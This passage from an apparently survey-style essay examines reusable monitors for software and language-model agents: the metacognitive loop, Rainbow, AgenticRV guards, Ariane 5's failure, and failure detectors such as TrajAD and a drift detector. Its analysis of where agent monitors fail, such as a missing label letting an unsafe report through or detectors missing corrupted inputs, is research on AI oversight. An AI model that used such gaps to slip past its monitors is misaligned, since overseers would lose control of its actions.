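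The reinforcement learner provides the most detailed evidence. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) placed a Q-learning program in an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. They let it take 10,000 actions, enough to learn a good policy, and then abruptly changed the rewards. The changes ranged from slight, such as swapping rewards of 19 and 21, to drastic, such as swapping a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10. They tested 22 changes, 20 times each, and measured performance as a share of the best possible average reward per action. The standard learner generally did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the size of the change and later performance.

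They then added five versions of the loop, each responding only after three violations. The simple version counted only missing rewards. The others also responded if rewards took three times as long as expected or if average performance fell well below expectation.

| Version | Response | Performance after the change | Performance in the last 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
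| Simple | Clear the Q-table | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive | Clear the Q-table | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Raise ε from 0.05 to 0.8 for 2,000 actions | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Raise ε to 0.8 and lower it gradually | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | Choose between clearing and exploring | 0.567 | – |

The sophisticated version scored each violation by its seriousness. For example, if an above-average reward fell from 25 to 5, each disappointment scored 3. Three of them made 9, above the threshold of 7, so the program cleared its table. Three minor surprises scored 1 each, so the program only raised ε by 0.3. It then waited 2,000 actions before responding again.

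This version's average was 7 per cent higher than the standard learner's. The gain came mostly from drastic changes, where even the simple version did much better than the standard learner. After slight changes the simple version did worse, because it threw away a table that was still nearly right. The results also depend on the period measured. Steady exploration had the lowest average but the highest performance at the end, since the program first gave up rewards to explore and then benefited from what it had learned. Anderson and colleagues expect that over a longer run the later gains would exceed the rewards given up early.

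Their papers differ on whether the best version ever did worse than the standard learner. The 2006 paper reports that it did as well or better in all cases. Haidarian and colleagues, and the later paper by Anderson and colleagues, report that a smarter loop did better overall but worse after mid-range changes. Neither summary gives figures. They may describe a different version, because their loop could also choose to do nothing, while the sophisticated version in 2006 always responded after three violations. Mid-range changes could plausibly be the hardest, because clearing the table and exploring both lose some reward, and after a mid-range change the benefit may barely make up for that loss.

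The 7 per cent also calls for some caution, because the researchers designed each new version to correct weaknesses in earlier ones and tested it on the same 22 changes. It might do less well on different changes. In similar experiments, two other learning methods, SARSA and Prioritized Sweeping, coped with changes about as well as Q-learning, and Anderson and colleagues inferred from this that the loop would help them equally. Schmill and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is a weak test of metacognition, because a programmer could easily have anticipated everything the loop did there and written it into the learner.

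The dialogue trials are closer to a real application. The original train-control program, TRAINS-96, responded to the user's "No" by sending the same train again. With a built-in loop, it chose a different train or, if there was no other, asked for the train's name. A later dialogue agent, ALFRED, could also ask the user what an unfamiliar word meant. These are convincing examples of useful behaviour, but the papers don't report how often the loop helped or how often it wrongly detected a problem in a conversation that was going well.

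### The tank that learned to shoot first

In the computer game Bolo, players drive tanks and capture small forts called pillboxes. The group's tank had a simple plan: find the nearest pillbox, drive over it, and repeat. The plan failed when the researchers added armoured pillboxes, which a tank can't drive over and which shoot at it. The standard tank kept driving up to the armoured pillboxes until they destroyed it. The game then supplied a new tank, which did the same.

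The version with a metacognitive loop included the expectation that moving would not destroy the tank. Anderson and colleagues report that when this expectation was violated, the networks led from the tank's "death" to an error in the plan, and then to a search procedure that the programmers had supplied. This procedure compared the times the plan had succeeded with the times it had failed, and found that the pillboxes' armour differed. It then looked for an action that would reduce armour. If no such action was known, it tried actions whose effect on armour was unknown until one worked. Firing worked, so the procedure added it to the plan.

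No programmer had told the tank to fire at pillboxes, so this is a better example of handling an unforeseen problem than anything in the grid. But the search procedure did most of the problem solving, and the networks only selected that procedure. The method also relied on repeated attempts, which were possible because the game replaces every destroyed tank. The owner of a real robot may not be able to run many such experiments.

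### Trials with the general module

*Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) reports that the team built a prototype of the general module and attached it to search-and-rescue robots, real and simulated Mars-style rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system. The team also configured the same software to connect to physical robots at three institutions. These hosts differ in their sensors, actions and purposes, which is evidence that the module can work with different kinds of host.

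Evidence that the general module helps its hosts is harder to find. Perlis and Cox state that the loop improved performance in every type of system where the group had implemented it. However, their list includes the grid and the tank game, and they give no scores for the general module's hosts. For the search-and-rescue robots, they describe a component that responds to frequent collisions by changing the robot's speed, its distance from obstacles and the time it spends planning. They call the component's networks "compatible with" the metacognitive loop, so the component may not have been the general module.

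The simulated rover was meant to be a harder test than the grid. When Schmill and colleagues described it, it had seven actions and eight sensors and state variables, and they could block its route or make a sensor malfunction. They planned to combine it with a dialogue system and a program that enforces security rules, so that one module would have to handle failures in all three and in the connections between them. At that point, only the rover and its control system were working.

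### How close it comes to "plug-and-play"

Haidarian and colleagues describe the connection between host and module as "basically 'plug-and-play'" because a designer needs to know only the host's expectations and corrections. The socket interface justifies that description of the connection. But the designer must also assign each correction a cost, and working out the expectations and corrections can be most of the job.

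The corrections may also require features that the host doesn't have. A recommendation to "replan" is useless to a host without a planner. The train-control program could revisit its choice of train only because its designers had made it store each step in its interpretation of a command. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues recognize that either the module must have enough access to change the host's internals, or the host must already have mechanisms that can carry out general recommendations.

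For dialogue, the monitor needed more than a list of expectations. Perlis and Cox explain that to test whether one core could serve many hosts, they first had to produce networks of indications, failures and repairs for each domain and extract what these had in common. For dialogue, this meant reviewing research on human and computer conversation and running experiments in which people talked to chatbots, to produce networks the module could use. Whether this counts against the monitor's generality depends on how much of the work the next dialogue host could reuse. If the networks also suited a different dialogue system, the work would be needed once per domain rather than once per host.

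The probabilities may also be specific to a host. Anderson and colleagues left open whether the links would have similar strengths across domains or whether each system would need its own. They also described the links between the networks as "very sparse" and said the module would need many more to reason in a truly general way.

The best evidence for the group's hypothesis is that the tank and the train-control program, which have almost nothing else in common, led to the same general diagnosis. In the analysis by Schmill and colleagues, both showed an unexpected change of state that resulted from an error in the host's models. However, "model error" is a broad category, and the researchers worked through both examples themselves while still developing the networks. The evidence would be stronger if the module reached useful diagnoses on a host that its developers had never considered.

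### Inside or outside the host

A designer who has to supply so much might prefer to build the loop into the host. In discussing ALFRED, McNany and colleagues note that a built-in loop can easily read and change any part of the agent's knowledge, but it shares the agent's resources and could slow its ordinary reasoning. They say an external module adds the overhead of connecting it, but may make the whole system more flexible.

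They proposed to compare the two on the simple problem of a user who doesn't answer. ALFRED expects each pause to stay below a limit. When a pause exceeds it, the initial version responds, "Please tell me what to do now," and repeats this at the same interval, even if the user has left. The expectation may be wrong because the user types slowly, in which case ALFRED should raise the limit. Or the user may have left, a problem that changing ALFRED's knowledge can't fix.

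The plan was to compare four arrangements: a built-in loop would handle both kinds of error, the external module would handle both, or each would handle one kind, in either combination. McNany and colleagues had nearly finished a pilot study of the fully external arrangement, with a person imitating part of the system. No results of the full comparison seem to have been published. They would have been valuable because only the monitor's position changed, while the host and the problem stayed the same.

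### The authors' replies

Schmill and colleagues insist that the loop is not "a kind of magic bullet". It may determine that it can't solve a problem, then request help or give up to avoid wasting time. Haidarian and colleagues apply this to the stuck robot, which should at least stop spinning its wheels even if it can't free itself. This is a reasonable defence of a modest module, but stopping and calling for help requires only the first of the three networks and a single response, so the defence does little to justify the other two networks.

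Anderson and colleagues argue that a designer needs less knowledge to write expectations about a system's own performance than about the world. They reason that the world is too large and changeable to model, whereas the system is relatively small and its designers know how to measure its performance. The module can also learn some expectations. Paisner, Perlis and Cox later developed a method for the note phase that learns to recognize different normal and abnormal states in simulated planning problems, so a designer doesn't have to describe each one.

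Psychologists have also found evidence that too much reflection can make people's decisions worse. Schmill and colleagues reply that this may apply only when ordinary thinking is working well. In their view, a violated expectation shows that something in the host has failed, so it is then appropriate to reflect and diagnose the problem.

That reply depends on the expectation being right, and the group's own grid experiments show that it may not be. The sensitive version sometimes went through three or four policies in a single run, although the rewards had changed only once. According to Anderson and colleagues, such a monitor improves performance only when *D* × *V* is greater than *F* × *I*, where *D* is the number of changes it correctly detects, *V* is the average gain from each, *F* is the number of false alarms and *I* is the average loss from each. Suppose that clearing the table after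 the real change gains 3,000 units of reward, and clearing it needlessly loses 1,200. With two false alarms the monitor still gains 600 units overall, but with three it loses 600.

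## How much can be reused from one host to the next

The hope behind the metacognitive loop is that attaching a monitor to its tenth host will take much less work than building a new one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Most of the work of monitoring is the same for every host.
2. The part that differs between hosts is small.
3. Engineers can check that part without examining the whole monitor again.
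4. A response that suits one host also suits another.

A monitor that meets only the first two premises would be easy to attach but might do nothing useful on its new host, or even harm it.

### Rainbow's shared machinery

Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *Rainbow*, describe a framework from Carnegie Mellon University that maintains a model of the host's architecture while the host runs. The model is a graph of components, such as clients and servers, and the connections between them. Each has properties such as load or bandwidth. The framework works in a loop:

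1. Probes measure the running host.
2. Gauges combine the measurements and update the model.
3. An evaluator checks the model against constraints, for example that every client's response time stays below a maximum.
4. If the host violates a constraint, an adaptation engine runs the repair strategy that the developer wrote for it.
5. A translation layer turns the strategy's operations into commands for particular machines, and effectors carry them out.

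The group applied Rainbow to two hosts. One was a web system in which clients sent requests to groups of servers. If responses to a client were too slow, its strategy added a server to an overloaded group, or moved the client if its connection had too little bandwidth. The other was a videoconferencing system, where one strategy moved a handheld user to a better proxy and another moved users to a cheaper gateway. The two hosts shared the probes for load and bandwidth. They couldn't share effectors, because each effector works on one type of component and the hosts had no component types in common.

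The prototype had about 102,000 lines of code. About 1,800 of these, or less than 2 per cent, were adaptation code and translation data that the hosts didn't share. According to Garlan and colleagues, what can be reused in general depends on whether the hosts have the same *style* (their types of component and the rules for connecting them) and the same *concern* (what the adaptation is meant to improve, such as performance or cost).

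| Style | Concern | What carries over besides the shared machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Nothing |
| Different | Same | Properties, mappings |
| Same | Different | Component types, rules, mappings, operators |
| Same | Same | Component types, rules, properties, mappings, operators |

Their table does not include repair strategies, although they mention in the text that strategies may be reusable when both style and concern match.

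On the web system, the framework's repairs soon brought client delays back down, whereas without them a client's delay never fell below two seconds again once it had risen above that. But noticing a problem took several seconds and fixing it took several more, so Garlan and colleagues recommend the approach for slow, system-wide trends. They also assume that every host offers access points for measuring and changing it.

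### What a retrofit cost

That assumption created a lot of work for a later host. In *Evolving an Adaptive Industrial Software System to Use Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation* (2013), Cámara, Correia and colleagues attached Rainbow to DCAS, a commercial program that collects data from wind towers, solar panels and other devices in power plants. DCAS already adapted itself by adding polling processes when requests piled up and by polling slow devices less often. The team removed these mechanisms, rebuilt them in Rainbow and recorded the hours this took.

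| Task | Hours spent on DCAS | Hours spent on Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Getting readings out | 45 | 22 |
| Carrying out changes | 35 | 12 |
| Server to connect the two | 15 | – |
| Removing the old mechanisms | 40 | – |
| Modelling the architecture | – | 20 |
| Writing repair strategies | – | 35 |
| Configuration | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 145 | 91 |

The first three rows cover connecting the monitor to the host and account for 129 of the 236 hours. Earlier hosts had public interfaces for operations such as starting a web server, but DCAS kept the equivalent functions internal, so the team had to restructure its code to reach them.

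Work on Rainbow itself took 91 hours, close to the 92 needed for an example news site. A third host, the web talk-show service TalkShoe, took 34 hours, but there Rainbow only reported problems with recordings to a human operator. Cámara and colleagues had to learn both systems, so they expect later projects to take less time.

The figure of 2 per cent should be read alongside these hours. Rainbow has 102,000 lines, but a particular host may need far fewer. The team removed 208 lines of mechanisms from DCAS and replaced them with 145 lines of strategies and tactics. Adding a feature that no host needs also raises a framework's share of reused code.

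A fairer test compares costs. If building the framework costs *F*, attaching it to a host costs *c* and writing a dedicated monitor costs *b*, then reuse saves work over *n* hosts only if

*F* + *nc* < *nb*.

If *c* is larger than *b*, reuse won't save work, however many hosts there are. The DCAS project measured *c*, but neither paper reports *b*, so they don't establish that attaching Rainbow took less work than writing a purpose-built monitor.

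After the retrofit, adjusting the strategies took minutes, whereas tuning the old mechanisms for a new location typically took about two person-days. If a person-day is eight hours and tuning in Rainbow takes almost no time, the time saved equals the 236 hours the retrofit took after about 15 locations. That number is realistic for this product, since the energy-management platform that DCAS serves runs in more than 15 countries, according to Cámara, Correia and colleagues (2015) in *Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System*. They also used Rainbow to automate the addition of new processing machines, which operators had previously done by hand.

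In a performance test, the team delayed a quarter of 100 simulated data streams by two seconds for ten minutes. Throughput fell from between 200 and 250 requests per second to below 50. When Rainbow copied the old behaviour, throughput recovered no sooner than in the original system, which stayed slow until the delay ended. When Rainbow used strategies that added polling processes more aggressively, throughput returned to normal after about 200 seconds. The improvement therefore came from the new strategies, which were specific to DCAS, and Rainbow's contribution was to make them easy to write.

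### AgenticRV and its 148 lines

Ferrando's system for monitoring language-model agents, AgenticRV, divides the work in a similar way. It converts events from three sources into one format. Two of them are LangGraph and MCP, and the third is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to one another. Every event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and a set of data. Only this outer envelope is standard, and the data inside still depend on what the source exposes. An event then passes through five steps:

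1. A *projection* selects the fields that a particular monitor may receive.
2. An *abstraction* converts them into that monitor's input, such as a list of true-or-false values.
3. The monitor gives a verdict in its own vocabulary.
4. A mapping translates the verdict into permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
5. A policy combines the translated verdicts, and the adapter carries out the decision.

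The policy reads only the translated verdicts and some control data, such as priorities and missed deadlines. Ferrando proves that engineers can replace one monitor with another without changing any decision, provided the translated verdicts and control data stay the same. The proof doesn't cover a replacement that reaches the same verdicts but misses deadlines the original met.

In AgenticRV, the adapters and much of the connection to each monitoring tool can be reused. The requirements, the trusted evidence, the choice of fields and the abstraction are specific to each application, and AgenticRV doesn't derive them automatically. For the incident-response agent, Ferrando installed the LangGraph adapter once and placed guards on six functions. One of the monitors was Reelay, an existing tool for rules about the order and timing of events. Connecting it required a list of 17 fields to include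 and four to exclude, 57 lines of code for the abstraction, a 15-line function that classifies reports, and a 76-line "facade" that manages Reelay's state. These 148 lines include comments and blanks, and Ferrando warns that they don't indicate how long the work took.

Ferrando and others had earlier built similar systems for robots and chatbots, which also separate event collection from the monitoring method. This supports the premise that much of the work is common across hosts, at least in the overall design.

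### Testing AgenticRV

The seven scripted sequences also tested whether two quite different monitors could control one agent. Reelay checked the timing rules, and a short program checked the reports. Ferrando combined them without changing the adapters or the core of AgenticRV. Together they stopped all six unsafe requests, which had all gone through when there was no monitor.

A second test used two sources at once. The agent received approvals through a LangGraph tool and sent reports through an MCP server. A report was allowed only if someone had approved the same incident. Seven more sequences contained eight report requests, six of them unsafe. Both monitors ran every time, and Ferrando varied only what Reelay received.

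| What Reelay received | Unsafe reports sent, of 6 | Safe reports blocked, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events from both sources, with incident labels | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without labels | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, with labels | 0 | 2 |

The error that occurred without labels was the mix-up of incidents described earlier. With only MCP events, Reelay never received the approvals, so it blocked both legitimate reports.

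To check the connection to Reelay, Ferrando wrote a separate program for the timing rules and compared its verdicts with Reelay's on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events, drawn from six types. All 5,910 verdicts matched. Because sequences of four events are too short to exceed every time limit, he also tested 35 combinations of older and newer approvals and backups. Reelay applied the limits correctly in each one.

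The adapter and monitors add little running time in absolute terms. A minimal LangGraph program took 0.22 milliseconds by itself, 0.92 with the adapter, and 1.33 with the adapter and one monitor. In a separate measurement, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 with eight. At that rate, eight monitors would add about 0.17 seconds to a task with 200 tool calls. Large events take longer. For 256 kilobytes of data, passing on all the fields added 0.25 milliseconds, and computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) added 0.75. The monitors in these measurements returned a result immediately, so the figures exclude the time a real monitor takes to produce a verdict. A monitor that calls a language model could take thousands of times longer than the framework around it.

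The tests confirm that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about reuse across hosts. Both blocking experiments concern incident response, so they don't show how many of the 148 lines a different application could keep. Ferrando didn't measure configuration time or compare against other guardrails. The MCP server ran in memory on the same machine, and the agent never handled two requests at once. In four further runs, a small language model chose the actions and the monitor blocked what it should, but one run per scenario can't show how often that would happen.

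### A valid configuration can still omit the evidence

The test with missing labels also shows a limit of checking the host-specific part separately. AgenticRV automatically checks that a configuration has the right structure and that the functions it names can be called, but such a check can't detect the missing labels. Reelay received well-formed input in all three arrangements, and Ferrando recorded no monitor failures or lost events, yet two of the arrangements gave wrong answers.

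A format check examines one event or configuration at a time. The event "report requested: yes" is valid whether the report concerns incident A or incident B. The sufficiency condition concerns whole runs. To check it, an engineer has to know what the rule means and which runs can occur on this host, and the format contains neither piece of information.

More testing of the monitor wouldn't necessarily reveal errors in the abstraction. Ferrando's comparison over 1,554 sequences used events that the abstraction had already simplified. If the abstraction had dropped something important, Reelay and the second program would have received the same incomplete input and produced the same wrong verdict.

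A better check starts from the rule. The engineer lists everything the answer depends on, such as which incident the approval covers, who gave it and how long ago, and traces each item to a field the monitor receives. The engineer can also search for a pair of runs that breaks the sufficiency condition, although failing to find one doesn't prove that the configuration is adequate.

The premise is therefore partly true. Reelay's algorithm doesn't need to be verified again for each new host, but someone does have to trace the evidence from the host's events to each rule. Copying a list of fields from one monitor to another isn't safe, because a monitor that searches reports for secrets needs the raw text, which Ferrando deliberately withheld from Reelay.

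### Ariane 5, where a reused response destroyed the host

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two guidance units that measured the rocket's position and motion. One was active and the other was a running backup. They had identical hardware and software, and the software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The failure developed as follows:

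1. A function that aligns the guidance unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed the launch team to resume an interrupted countdown quickly. On Ariane 5 it had no use.
2. The function computed a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, and the value became too large for a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The attempt to convert it caused an error.
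3. The error handling in each unit reported a failure, stored the details and shut down the processor. The backup did this first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle.
4. The main computer could no longer switch to the backup. It interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

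A form of self-monitoring built into the units detected the error correctly, but the response to it was fatal. According to the board, the Ariane programme had designed its error handling for random hardware faults. If a chip fails in one unit, shutting that unit down makes sense because the other one still works. But this was a design error in software that both units ran, so the same response shut down two healthy units. They couldn't restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown is too difficult. The board suggests the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. Since the alignment function was useless by then, ignoring its error would probably have been harmless.

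The software had worked well for years on Ariane 4, apparently because that rocket's trajectory never produced so large a value, so its record there didn't show that the response was right. Engineers had analysed the conversions and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but not the other three, including this one, because they believed those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

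Testing the connection didn't reveal the problem either. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board reports that the full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the guidance units. The real unit took part only in tests of electrical integration and low-level communication with the main computer, the hardware equivalent of a format check. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure.

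Ariane 5 is a single case, but responses for language-model agents may transfer poorly too. An agent's *harness* is the program around the model that runs its tools, manages its memory and handles errors and retries. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four harnesses with four models on tasks such as repairing software and working in a terminal. They collected 52,168 runs, including some with two further systems. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the type of task. OpenCode came first on average across models, so some of its advantages carried over. Zhang and colleagues still recommend adapting the rules for observation, recovery and resource use to the model and the task. They compared complete harnesses, so their results don't show how much of the variation came from recovery rules.

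### Must a good regulator be a model?

If so much depends on the host, one might suspect that every effective monitor needs a model of its host. A famous theorem seems to prove this. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in a state *s* and a regulator that takes an action *r*. Together these determine an outcome *z*. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator may choose its action at random, with probabilities that depend on *s*. Regulation is best when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by their entropy:

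*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*).

Suppose a room is cold or hot with equal probability, and that heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it mild. A regulator that always does this produces a mild room every time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it fails to heat a cold room one time in ten, the room stays cold 5 per cent of the time overall, and the entropy rises to about 0.29 bits.

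The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a function *h* from the system's states to the regulator's actions. The proof has two steps:

- Suppose an optimal regulator, in some state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers the entropy. But the regulator was already optimal, so this is impossible. In each state, all the actions it uses must lead to the same outcome.
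- It can therefore keep one of these actions for each state and drop the rest without changing any outcome. Its action is now a function of the state.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". This sense of "model" is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the proof covers only some good regulators. For example, a regulator that picks at random between two equally good heaters in a room is optimal, but its action isn't a function of the room's state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex".

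The word "model" is a bigger problem. People usually mean something that reconstructs the system's variables, but the theorem's definition also includes functions that ignore their input. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the "most misleading" its author has seen in mathematics. For example, if a monitor shuts its host down immediately, whatever state the host is in, the outcome is always "host off". The entropy is therefore zero, which makes the monitor an optimal regulator. It also counts as a model of the host under the theorem's definition, although it contains no information about the host. The example also shows that low entropy need not mean a good outcome.

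The theorem also lets the regulator's action depend directly on the system's state, while a real monitor receives only a trace. Later work has tried to find a stronger result. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the theorem holds only in limited settings and proposes a probabilistic alternative, based on how much a regulator simplifies the system's output. Virgo and colleagues use a different notion of a model. They start from a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees, and assume that the regulator and environment can stay within that set forever. They prove that an observer can interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that the regulator updates consistently as it receives input. Their theorem applies to every good regulator, but the beliefs depend on how the observer chooses to describe the system and may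 be trivial.

None of these results rules out a monitor that works on any host. A monitor that always stops the host and calls for help needs no knowledge of it, and for some hosts that is good enough. But if two hosts need different responses to the same event, a monitor that can't tell them apart will be wrong on at least one. This follows from the same reasoning as Ferrando's sufficiency condition and doesn't require the good regulator theorem. For example, when a processor reports an error, restarting it may be right for a web server, but it was impossible for Ariane's guidance units. To respond correctly to both hosts, a monitor needs information that distinguishes them. In Rainbow, this information is in the architectural model and strategies; in AgenticRV, it is in the abstraction and rules; and in the metacognitive loop, it is in the expectations, corrections and costs that the host's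 designer declares.

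## Detecting failures in language-model agents

A language-model agent has no complete specification of correct behaviour. If a user asks why sales fell in March, a monitor has to check the agent's report against partial rules, learned expectations or another model's assessment.

The agent's behaviour also varies between runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of one model attempting each of 500 programming tasks ten times. On 203 of the tasks, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A difference from the last successful run is therefore weak evidence of failure.

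Agents also act through tools, so an error can delete a file or send a payment long before the final answer. To prevent such harm, a monitor has to judge runs before they finish. Operators can replace the agent's model or its harness, and either change can alter what a healthy run looks like.

### Four things a monitor can read

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its layers compute numbers called activations, which the model uses to compute a probability for every possible token. A monitor can use the tokens, activations and probabilities, as well as the agent's tool calls.

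| What the monitor reads | Access it needs | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the transcript | The agent's log (black-box) | A judge can still read it, but may meet unfamiliar errors |
| Tool calls and their results | Callbacks or a proxy (black-box) | Fixed checks still apply if the tools and task stay the same; learned norms need new healthy runs |
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them, which many closed models' providers don't | The normal range may shift, so thresholds need resetting |
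| Hidden activations | The model's weights or a hook inside it (white-box) | A detector may work on a close relative, but otherwise needs translation or retraining |

### A second model as judge

A judge is a second model that reads the transcript and decides whether something has gone wrong. Any capable model can attempt this with suitable instructions, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained one for the job. They needed many faulty runs with the first wrong step marked, and produced them as follows:

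1. They collected successful runs on 13 tasks in five areas, including mathematics, programming and web navigation.
2. They changed one step in each run. Some changes made the task fail, for example through a wrong tool or a false assumption. Others added a useless detour, or made the agent carry on when the task was finished or impossible.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the run as it might have continued after the error. The position of the change served as the label.

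With the original runs, this gave 63,484 examples, half of them faulty. The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to output a verdict and the number of the first wrong step. While an agent is running, the judge reads its steps so far at fixed intervals. If it finds a fault, the harness can return the agent to the point before the error.

On new runs of the same tasks, the trained judge had a recall of 82 per cent (the share of faulty runs it flagged) and a precision of 83 per cent (the share of its alarms that were right). Without the training, the same model had a recall of 69 per cent and a precision of 79 per cent. The difference was larger in finding the error, where the trained judge identified the exact step and its content in 54 per cent of cases and the untrained one in 6 per cent.

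The team also trained a judge on four of the five areas, leaving out the one in which agents act in a physical or simulated environment. In that area, the judge detected faulty runs almost as well as one trained on all five, but its success rate in locating the error was 38 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the judge trained on all five. Detecting errors seems to carry over to new tasks better than locating them.

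However, all these errors are artificial. A judge could learn to recognize the switch from one model's writing to another's, which doesn't happen in a real failure. The test runs also continue past the error, so the judge could use later steps that a live monitor wouldn't have received yet.

A general-purpose judge did less well on recordings of live agents. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts built from such recordings. It detected 55 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of healthy cases. It recognized all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18 per cent of those in which somebody had corrupted the information the agent received. Newer models may be much better judges, but each check still requires a model call, and a judge may make the same mistakes as the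 host.

### Learning what healthy runs look like

Dubey's own detector makes no model calls and needs no examples of failure. It learns from healthy runs and raises an alarm when small deviations add up:

1. An adapter turns each step into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarize the text, four describe the token probabilities, and the rest record such things as the type of action, the delay and any error.
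2. A small network predicts each step's numbers from the steps before it. Most of its connections are random and fixed, so fitting it takes 1.7 seconds.
3. The detector compares the prediction with the actual step and scales the error by what is usual in healthy runs. The result is a surprise score *z*.
4. It keeps a running sum, *S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *z*<sub>t</sub> − κ), where the constant κ cancels out ordinary variation.
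5. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold that 95 per cent of a separate set of healthy runs never reached.

As an invented example, suppose κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. While the agent is healthy, surprises of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6 give sums of 0, 0 and 0.1. Then the agent starts to drift, and every surprise is 1.2. The sum rises by 0.7 a step, to 0.8, 1.5, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.6, and the alarm goes off at the fifth drifting step, although no single step was very unusual. The detector keeps separate sums for text, probabilities and actions and uses the highest, so that a change in the four probability numbers isn't hidden by the other 39.

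Dubey reports that in simulation this detector found 71 per cent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 4.4 per cent, close to the intended 5. The simulator generated the 43 numbers directly, without a language model. Dubey bases no claim about deployment on this result, and the detector did worse with real agents.

| Test | Failures detected | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated readings | 71% | 4.4% |
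| Live agent | 54% | 17% |
| AFTraj-2K, a collection from another team | 4.8% | 5% intended |

The detector did poorly on AFTraj-2K partly because 61 per cent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, before the sum could grow. It still ranked the runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 75 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The threshold that suited the detector's usual hosts was evidently wrong for AFTraj-2K.

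Detection also depends on the type of failure. Across nine sets of real runs, the detector found between 48 and 100 per cent of endless loops, but at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent had received the wrong document. An agent that works normally with false information shows few signs that such a detector can pick up. Removing token probabilities from four sets of runs left the AUROC unchanged, so operators of closed models may lose little by not having them.

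After a change of model, the detector did little better than chance until it was recalibrated. Dubey fitted it to healthy runs of Qwen2.5-7B, then used it on Llama 3.1-8B with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.53, and it raised alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. The AUROC rose to 0.89 when Dubey fitted the detector to healthy Llama runs instead. Fitting takes seconds, but someone must first collect runs under the new host's exact settings and confirm that they are healthy.

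Some simpler checks still worked after the change of model. One recomputes any total the agent reports from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. On 120 runs that Dubey collected after writing the checks, they caught 93 per cent of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Without any adjustment for Llama, they caught all 110 of its failures and raised no false alarms, though only ten of its runs were healthy. These checks carry over between models because the task defines the right answer, as it does in Freivalds' test for matrices. The first check can't be applied to a report on why sales fell, because there is no total to recompute.

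### Steps that do not fit the history

In teams of agents that pass messages to one another, one agent's error can also mislead the rest. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such teams called MASC. It too learns only from normal runs.

1. An encoder converts the task, the agents' roles and the messages so far into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings.
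2. A language model with a small trained layer uses these to predict the embedding of the next step, *x̂*.
3. Once the agent has produced the step, MASC computes its actual embedding *x* and the score α‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + β(1 − cos(*x̂*, *p*)).
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate agent rewrites the step before the others receive it.

The first term is large when the step differs from what the model predicted from the history. In the second term, *p* is a prototype, the learned centre of normal steps, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This term is meant to steady the score early in a run, when there is little history. It doesn't contain *x*, so it can detect an unusual situation but not a bad response to it.

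The method has difficulty with small factual errors. If one agent asks for Peru's population and another replies with Chile's, the wrong figure may have almost the same embedding as the right one. In the 2025 version of the paper, Shen and colleagues found that faulty steps often look normal out of context, which is why MASC uses the history.

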